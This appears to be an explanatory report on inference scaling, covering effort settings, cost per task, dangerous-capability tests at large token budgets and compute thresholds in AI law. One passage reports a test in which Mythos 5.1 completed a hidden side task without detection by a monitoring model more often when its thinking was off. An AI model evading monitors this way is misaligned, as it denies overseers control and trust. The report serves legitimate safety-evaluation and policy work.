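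One way to avoid paying for unnecessary effort is to run the model at low effort first and rerun it at the highest setting only if the first answer fails a check. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, for every model on every test. The median saving was 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA. On Terminal-Bench, it raised every model's score but cost more for four of the eight models. Asking the models to choose their own effort from the task description was not consistently better than choosing it at random.

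The method depends on a reliable checker, which it had in the tests. It also gets a second attempt at any task it fails the first time, which accounts for some of its success. If the cheap run costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂ and the cheap one solves a share p of the tasks, the average cost is c₁ + (1 − p)c₂, which is less than c₂ when p is greater than c₁/c₂. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.42 per task at low effort and $6.24 at max, according to Artificial Analysis, so low effort would need to solve more than about 23% of the tasks to save money. The true figure is probably higher, because the tasks that low effort can solve tend to be cheap at high effort too. The same calculation applies to trying a small model first and a large one after it fails.

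### Prices per task in 2026

A model's price per token is a poor guide to what a task costs. By Artificial Analysis' count, GPT-6 Astra at max effort wrote 54.3 million tokens on the Intelligence Index but read 1.68 billion, because an agent rereads its history at every step. The output cost about $2,700 at $50 per million tokens. The input would have cost $16,800 at the full price of $10 per million. OpenAI discounts input by 90% when it can reuse the keys and values cached from the previous step, so the input would have cost only $1,680 if every token had been cached.

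Cost per task takes all this into account. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates it by dividing the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. Developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so price tier has to serve as a proxy for size.

When a smaller model had to work near its limit to match a larger one's score, the larger model at lower effort was often cheaper. In the clearest example, Artificial Analysis found in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at high or extra-high effort could outscore the lower-tier Claude Sonnet 5 at a lower cost per task. At max effort, Sonnet 5 cost $1.53 per task and Opus 5 cost $2.03, so Opus 5 was cheaper only because it could do as well at a lower effort setting.

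Even that comparison used Sonnet 5's promotional launch price, which Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* gives as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At the regular $3 and $15, Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task and the higher-tier Opus 4.8 about $1.97, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*. Opus 4.8's tokens cost two-thirds more, but it needed fewer of them. It also scored higher, by 56 to 53. Sonnet 5 was cheaper per task only at the promotional price.

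A newer model in a lower tier can beat an older one above it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that on a programming test, Opus 5 at max effort came within 0.5% of the best score of Claude Fable 5, a model in the tier above, at half the cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that on a test of office work, Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on quality and cost $17.79 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5. Opus 5 was the newer model in these two comparisons and in the one with Sonnet 5, so some of its advantage probably had nothing to do with size or effort.

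OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models together, which removes that problem. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every setting of the middle model, Terra, some setting of the cheaper Luna or the more expensive Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less. If price reflects size, the cost of reaching a given score did not consistently rise or fall with size.

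A small model is far cheaper for work it can do with little effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that, on an earlier version of the index, Luna at low effort cost about $0.01 per task and GPT-6 Astra at low effort cost $0.46. But Luna scored at most 52 at any effort setting, while Astra's best score was 61. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that, for every Astra setting, no other model it had tested scored as high for less money.

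An older comparison comes closest to matching a small model that thinks longer against a larger one that thinks briefly. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's small o4-mini model wrote about 43 million tokens at high effort, while GPT-5.2 wrote about 5 million at low effort. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calculates that GPT-5.2 cost roughly a third as much, even though each of its tokens cost more. But GPT-5.2 came out eight months later, and Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall 2.9- to 4.6-fold in eight months, so the general trend could explain the whole saving.

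## Capability tests run at large budgets

Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities has to find out what it could do for a user willing to spend far more than a customer who just wants a good enough answer for the money. Most such tests give an AI agent a task, such as breaking into a computer system, and stop it after a set number of tokens, so an agent that would have succeeded soon afterwards counts as having failed.

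Extra tokens used to make little difference, because agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025. The newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

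The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI calls a plot of score against tokens a capability curve.

### Raising the limit on seven tests

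Those results covered only cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues then tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven tests. Token limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million per attempt.

In the main experiment, each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions, nearly 24,000 attempts in all. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved. It could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or a second model judged that it was repeating itself. When the record of its work grew too long, the model summarized the earlier steps and continued.

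The study ran all the models at high reasoning effort and varied how long an agent could work on a task. The token counts include everything the agent read and reread, so a total of 10 million tokens may include far fewer tokens of new reasoning.

For each attempt, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a right answer. They could then count how many attempts would have succeeded under any lower limit, so one set of runs was enough to draw a whole curve of success rate against token limit.

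The table shows the average gain when the token budget rises from the highest level other testers usually allow to the limit in this study. The last column converts this to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming steady growth between the two budgets.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
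| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Budgets above the usual level raised scores a lot on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, although the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of plus or minus 11 points. HealthBench scores barely changed, even at 625 times the usual budget.

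Scores on both software tests rose only slightly, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench limit was only about a third above the usual maximum, and a gain of 1.3 points is fairly large for such a small increase. The SWE-Bench Pro limit nearly doubled, and scores hardly changed.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a much larger gain, about 25% on the two software tests. It measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the paper starts from the top of the usual range. Both starting points are defensible because testers' limits vary widely. TerminalBench's time limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. The median limit is 15 minutes, so the lower starting point is closer to ordinary practice for most tasks, and the paper's 1.3-point gain understates how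 much capability ordinary tests miss.

### Deciding whether a curve has levelled off

If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, it shows only the least that the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by measuring the rise over the last doubling of the budget and converting it to a rate per tenfold increase:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

A model that scores 60% at half the limit and 61.5% at the full limit has a g of 1.5 ÷ 0.301 (log₁₀ 2), or about 5 points per tenfold increase in the limit. The paper treats a g below 1 point as weak remaining growth.

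By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

A model can easily pass the threshold by luck, because one point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 12 FrontierMath problems and ten attempts at each, a single late success adds 0.8 points and gives a g of 2.8. On the short cybersecurity tasks, two late successes in 355 attempts are enough to pass. The evidence from those tasks is convincing mainly because all ten models passed.

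A flat curve also needs careful interpretation. On HealthBench, almost every attempt ended early because the model kept repeating an answer, so the flat curve doesn't show that models thought for 10 million tokens without improving. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the share of HealthBench questions with at least one answer above a middling score rose from 50% to 78%. Coverage rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. As in the sampling experiments described earlier, only someone who can pick out the best answer benefits from these gains.

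### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues divide progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves at least twice, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens those successes take.

Most of the progress came from reach and reliability. On the short cybersecurity tasks, the newest model was an estimated 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a task of average difficulty within its reach. The estimated difference was 25 points on TerminalBench and only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every test in the analysis except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six tests. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the cybersecurity tasks and about two-thirds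 as many on TerminalBench, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

A larger budget can make up for some of a small model's weaknesses but not others. An inefficient model needs more tokens and an unreliable one needs more attempts, but neither helps with a task the model can't do at all. Two small models with the same low score could therefore pose very different risks.

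AISI says newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, this pattern is clear for cybersecurity, FrontierMath and TerminalBench but weak or absent on the other tests. MIRI found in its pooled comparison that the largest useful budget had grown over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI also measures a model's cybersecurity ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The estimate depends heavily on the token budget.

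| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Estimate for the leading models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

With 20 times the budget, the weaker model reaches a horizon of 4 hours, compared with 2 hours for the leading models on the small budget. At equal budgets, its horizon is at most a third of theirs. If its horizon grows steadily between the two budgets, it needs about 16 million tokens, six times the small budget, to reach 2 hours.

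AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the weaker model's sixfold gain from a larger budget equals about a year of progress. Progress also appears faster when models are tested at larger budgets. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 3.

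The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token limit, the latest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, but acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do.

This example shows that a bigger budget can reverse a ranking, but it compares model generations rather than sizes. The developers don't publish the models' parameter counts, so the weaker model could be the larger one. The evidence that a bigger budget can reverse the ranking of a small model and a large one comes from the controlled comparisons described earlier, such as the one between the two gpt-oss models.

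Researchers also disagree about what the extra tokens do. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer tasks take more work, for an AI as for a person. If a model's cost stays at the same fraction of a human's as tasks get longer, it is not getting extra ability from extra thinking. AISI's data fit this account fairly well. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with human time to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long took between 5 and 10 times as many tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

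A larger token budget can let a model finish a task that is long for any model, and it can also let a small model make up for its size. If a large model needs 5 million tokens for a task and a small one needs 20 million, only the extra 15 million make up for being small. A rise in one model's time horizon combines both effects, so it doesn't show how far thinking can replace size. The distinction hardly matters for a safety test, because a limit that stops an agent halfway through a long attack makes the agent look less dangerous than it is in either case.

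### Consequences for testing small models

A low score may reflect the budget, so testers can't show that a small model lacks a capability by running it only at its default setting. The 12 models in the AISI research were all leading models when they came out, so the research doesn't show how a much smaller model would perform at 50 million tokens. But gpt-oss-20b's large gain on competition mathematics at high effort is enough reason not to rely on a single setting.

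Testers therefore need to measure each model's performance across a range of budgets at each effort setting. They need separate runs for each model and effort setting, but not for each budget, because one run to a high limit also gives the result for every lower limit. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a lower limit, which may not be true if it knows the limit and hurries.

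The grid should also cover repeated attempts, since an attacker can try more than once. If a small model's score has stopped rising with budget and the model still fails dangerous tasks over many attempts, a tester has some basis for calling it safe. If the score is still rising, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that spending more would not let a model do more.

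Even a full grid of results describes a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on interactive puzzles whose rules the agent must discover. At the "max" effort setting, with software that let it carry forward only its own notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,000. At the lower "high" setting, with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. McFadyen and colleagues used one deliberately simple set-up for every model, so they present their results as a lower bound.

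### Cost

The usual argument for small budgets is that large ones cost too much. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of its 71 short tasks would therefore cost about $3,600 per model. Testing three models at five effort settings each would cost about $53,000 if the average stayed the same. A government institute can afford that, but a small research group might not be able to, and tests that need human graders or laboratory work would cost far more.

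A smaller test can answer some questions. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive model generations apart. The full test took 535 runs with up to 50 million tokens each. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a model will become able to do, and safety testers most need to know about those tasks.

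Irregular proposes measuring an attacker's cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts that can no longer succeed. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on their harder tasks and suggest using it to choose a budget.

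The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can still be a poor guide to what a model can do. A model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one. An attacker with many similar targets might prefer short attempts. One who needs to break into a particular system might have to make long attempts, because short ones may never succeed against it.

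Cost per success can also count against smaller models. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports how well general-purpose models control robots.

| Model | Success rate | Median turns | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.0% | 301 | $93.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.5% | 103 | $18.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.0% | 73 | $11.2 |

Sonnet 5 has the lowest price per token of the three models, but it took about three times as many turns as Opus 5 and succeeded a third as often. Working longer did not make up for its lower ability on these tasks. This comparison again uses price tier as a proxy for size, and Fable 5.1 is also newer than the other two.

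### Feedback and flat curves

Telling a model whether its answer is right gives it help that many users couldn't provide. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no clear effect on eventual success on the other three tests.

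Even the condition without feedback was generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was right, while a real user would have to know which one to believe. When they counted only the first or only the last answer, scores fell on most tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. But larger budgets had the same effect under all three scoring methods.

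This objection matters more for some dangers than for others. Someone breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an attack worked, so tests with feedback are realistic. In a biological experiment, someone following a model's instructions might not learn for weeks that the instructions were wrong, and might never learn why, so a high score reached with instant feedback would overstate the risk.

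Performance also levels off early in some cybersecurity tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which describes a joint testing exercise with two unnamed models, reports that a much larger budget brought one of them only negligible gains on Cybench, a set of security tasks. Nearly all the successes on tasks the models could solve took fewer than 2.5 million tokens, and success rates rose much more slowly after about 150,000. The models may not have been capable enough to benefit from a larger budget. AISI and Irregular likewise saw smaller gains in older models, and they cite METR results suggesting that some software tasks don't benefit from very large budgets either.

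In July 2026, METR wrote that on most tasks today, an AI agent's score probably flattens sooner than a human's as spending rises. Very large budgets are therefore most useful for the strongest models on long tasks with clear feedback. A few thousand tokens may be enough to show everything a weak model can do on a knowledge test, but a tester can confirm this only by trying a larger budget at least once.

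### What developers report

Readers often can't tell what budget was used for a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the tests in their study, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and 42 gave no token budget. AISI asks testers to state their limits on tokens, turns, money and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test that stopped too early.

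Two system cards from September 2026, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, partly do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results at several reasoning efforts on ExploitBench, a test in which models build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra got full marks even at the lowest effort tested. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated, because on one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using another it recalled from its training.

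OpenAI's security experts ran Astra at its Ultra setting with up to 64 subordinate agents and asked it to attack widely used software. After 29 hours, it produced a working attack on a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. A test limited to a few million tokens would probably miss an ability like this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports how persistence affected results on ExploitBench. With up to 300 turns, the model reached an average of 11.80 of the 16 steps towards a complete attack. The average rose to 12.61 when the software prompted the model to continue each time it stopped early.

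Both companies also used ExploitGym, a set of 869 known software flaws, but they measured the budget differently. OpenAI plots success against output tokens, while Anthropic gives results after 2 and 6 hours. Both sets of results show that the budget matters, but readers can't use them to compare the two models at an equal budget.

In tests of behaviour, more thinking doesn't always produce the more worrying result. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 could complete a hidden side task without being caught by another model monitoring it. It succeeded in 22% of attempts with thinking off and 13.9% with thinking on. The written reasoning may have helped the monitor catch it. A tester who assumed the highest effort was the most dangerous, and ran only that, would have missed the higher rate.

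## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Several laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A high threshold also exempts most companies, because few can afford such large training runs. But if longer thinking can replace some of the training, a model below the threshold might do things that legislators expected only from models above it.

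### What the laws count

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. By the simple rule for training compute, training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

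California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Developers must publish a report on each new model above that threshold, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws that, like California's, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

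Neither the EU's threshold nor California's includes the computation a model uses to think when it answers users after release. The two thresholds differ on whether they include the computation used to produce training data.

| Computation | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data with a model | Counts | Not mentioned |
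| Thinking after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The EU entry for generated data comes from recital 111 of the Act, which covers methods meant to improve a model before deployment and gives synthetic data generation as an example. In the first section's example, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose an 80-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens of candidate solutions, and the developer included the best 1 trillion in that training data. Generating all 10 trillion would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so counting that compute would raise the total more than fourfold. Neither law mentions the compute used earlier to train the larger model.

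*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the EU threshold as not addressing inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the research organisation GovAI, Oxford researcher Toby Ord points out that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to account for inference compute. Both are right, because the code's requirement applies to models already classed as posing systemic risk under the Act. Developers of those models have to consider what the models can do with long thinking, but long thinking does not bring a smaller model over the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities.

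### Ord's two arguments

Ord first set out the problem in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, when reasoning models were only a few months old. His rule of thumb treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

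A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so it should perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord's version of this example gives 10²⁷ FLOP. The model's training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with well over the California threshold.

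The extra computation is affordable for someone with only a few important tasks. If an answer normally costs half a cent, one produced with 10,000 times the compute costs $50. No company could serve millions of customers that way, but a person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon might need only a few good answers. Ord therefore expects longer thinking to make stolen and openly released models less attractive for commercial use, because the user still has to pay for the inference. He also expects it to make more of these models capable enough for a small number of dangerous tasks.

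The weak point is the factor of 10,000. Ord accepted that many methods stop helping well before that, and that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. He expected developers to raise this limit, and noted that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But o3 was a different and better-trained model, so the comparison doesn't show how much one model gains from a 10,000-fold increase.

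Ord's other argument is that a developer can have a model think at length, train a new model to produce equally good answers without the long thinking, and then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way. Its network guided a search through possible moves, and further training brought the network's own first choices closer to the moves the search had found. After 40 days of training, the program was rated 5,185 with search. The network alone was rated 3,055, about the level of a strong professional, so training had given its fast play much of the benefit of slow play.

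Ord doesn't know whether this would work for language models, and noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet shown it working. Progress might stop after a few rounds, or continue only in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. If it does work, a threshold based on training compute should cover the resulting model in the EU, where the compute used to generate training data counts toward the threshold. But Ord reads the EU's duties as beginning only when a company puts the model on the EU market, so the company could improve its models for several rounds without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites legal research that finds the Act applies to AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out in detail what that would require for inference.

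### How far the reply goes

Ruiloba Portilla responded to Ord in an August 2026 analysis for MIRI, using data from released models. Extra tokens brought shrinking gains in every release period he studied. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget, so the best performance required both more training compute and more tokens. The shrinking gains agree with Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney's *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), which derives the logarithmic rise in accuracy described earlier.

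By October 2025, Ord had moved partway toward this view. The February essay has a section on "breaking" governance by compute thresholds, but the GovAI report uses the word "complicate" instead. He now argues that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute, which can also think for longer.

This reply works well if a threshold is meant to pick out the most capable models, but less well if it is meant to pick out models that can do a particular kind of harm. Suppose a model needs a certain level of skill to help someone break into a power station. A model below the threshold that reaches that level after an hour of thinking can still help with the attack, even if a larger model could have done so in a minute. The larger model's lead shows that training compute still ranks models fairly well, but not that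 models below the threshold are safe.

Ruiloba Portilla's data also leave out the method in which a model makes repeated attempts and a checker chooses among them. Villalobos and Atkinson's highest estimates of how much training compute can be saved were for this method.

He finds Ord's argument about training data harder to answer. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size the standard recipe recommends, which makes them cheaper to run. By his median estimate, the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' index has fallen about 73-fold a year, though his other methods gave figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Long reasoning for use as training data is therefore getting much cheaper to produce. Public data does not show whether any company feeds it back into training over repeated rounds.

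### The size of the margin

A legislator could account for longer thinking by lowering the threshold. If thinking can replace nine-tenths of a model's training compute, a law meant to cover every model that performs as well as a quick-answering one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP needs a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The table applies this reasoning to the three estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson described earlier.

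| Kind of task | Training compute that thinking could replace | Threshold to match 10²⁶ | Threshold to match 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Tasks with steps in sequence or separable parts | 100 times | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10²² to 10²³ | 10²¹ to 10²² |

The evidence from released models mostly supports the first row. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding that reasoning models did as well on three science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match models trained with ten times as much compute. The measured exchange rate on GPQA-Diamond was similar. None of these results shows that longer thinking can make up for a hundredfold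 difference in training compute. However, Ord's rule implies that it can replace a factor of about 25 to 125 in training compute, if thinking stops helping after a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in inference compute.

Legislators should therefore allow at least a tenfold margin, and a hundredfold margin would be cautious. A margin is needed all the more because both thresholds predate reasoning models. EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023, and 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which has since been rescinded. At the time, people had in mind models that answered with little or no reasoning.

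Lower thresholds would cover many more models. According to estimates in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10²³, so both are below the EU's current threshold. Lowering it tenfold would cover gpt-oss-120b but not gpt-oss-20b, which beat the larger model on several tests by thinking longer. Lowering it a hundredfold would cover both, along with the small model in the first section's example and similar models.

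Smaller developers would bear much of that cost. When a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP came up in the American debate in November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would burden them and favour better-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

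The duties can vary with the amount of compute, which makes a low threshold easier to accept. MIRI's proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10²². These thresholds differ by a factor of 100, which is about the same as the cautious margin for longer thinking. However, Ruiloba Portilla considers how much to allow for inference an open question.

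### Better algorithms are a separate cause

Four days after Sacks spoke, new figures came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 paper behind the simple rules for compute. He reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them considerably less, and that some had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models.

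Most of the year's Claude models were therefore below California's compute threshold. Anthropic may still have duties under the law, since training one model above the threshold is enough to make a developer subject to it, but the law would not require a report on new models below the threshold.

These figures are not evidence that longer thinking has replaced training. A model's total training compute doesn't indicate how long it thinks, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. These let a developer get more from the same training compute, even if the finished model writes no more than before, whereas longer thinking gets more from a model that already exists.

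Algorithmic progress and longer thinking also call for different remedies. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in 1.3 to 3.3 years, and 10²⁴ in twice that time. Longer thinking also reduces the training compute needed, but only until the model's score levels off, although better methods can move that point. A legislator can allow for longer thinking with a margin that is revisited occasionally, but has to keep lowering the threshold to allow for algorithmic progress. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions from 2027.

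Reinforcement learning belongs partly to both causes. Both laws count it as training, but one of its main effects is to teach a model to use long reasoning. Kaplan compared several models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives these values for OpenAI's models.

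| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, so o1's 15.5-point lead came from later training and from its longer thinking. The figures don't show how much each contributed. To find out, someone would have to run o1 with almost no reasoning and see how much of its lead remained.

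Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. As the table shows, a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a compute threshold misses, but it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning or longer thinking.

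### Other ways to choose models for scrutiny

Ord suggests a two-level threshold that would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and any model above about 10²⁴ FLOP whose later training lets it benefit from long thinking. The second group was small when he proposed this. Most providers now train their models to reason at several effort settings, so the condition on later training would exclude few new models, and the rule would be close to a plain threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

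The sum of training and inference compute would be a poor basis for a threshold, although it sounds simpler. In the first section's example, the 80-billion-parameter model took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ to write one short answer. Thinking 10,000 times as long about one question would add less than a millionth to the total. Counting every answer the model ever gives would measure how much people use it, because 31 billion short answers would use 10²⁵ FLOP without any long thinking.

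A formula like Ord's avoids this by multiplying instead of adding, but the exchange rate between inference and training is too uncertain to write into law. Ord estimates that each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference could therefore count as anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Users also choose how much inference to run, so the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that such a law would regulate uses of a model instead of the model itself.

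Regulators could instead test what models can do, using enough inference compute to make the results meaningful. Ord notes that the AI Act would allow classification based on capability, whereas SB 53 would not. This is the most direct answer to the problem, because a dangerous small model would fail the test however little compute was used to train it. The main difficulties are that a low score is convincing only if more inference compute would no longer raise it, and that a model must exist before it can be tested. Regulators can still use a compute threshold to choose which models need the full set of tests, provided the threshold is low enough to account for longer thinking. Kaplan favours a mix of measures, including capability indexes, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

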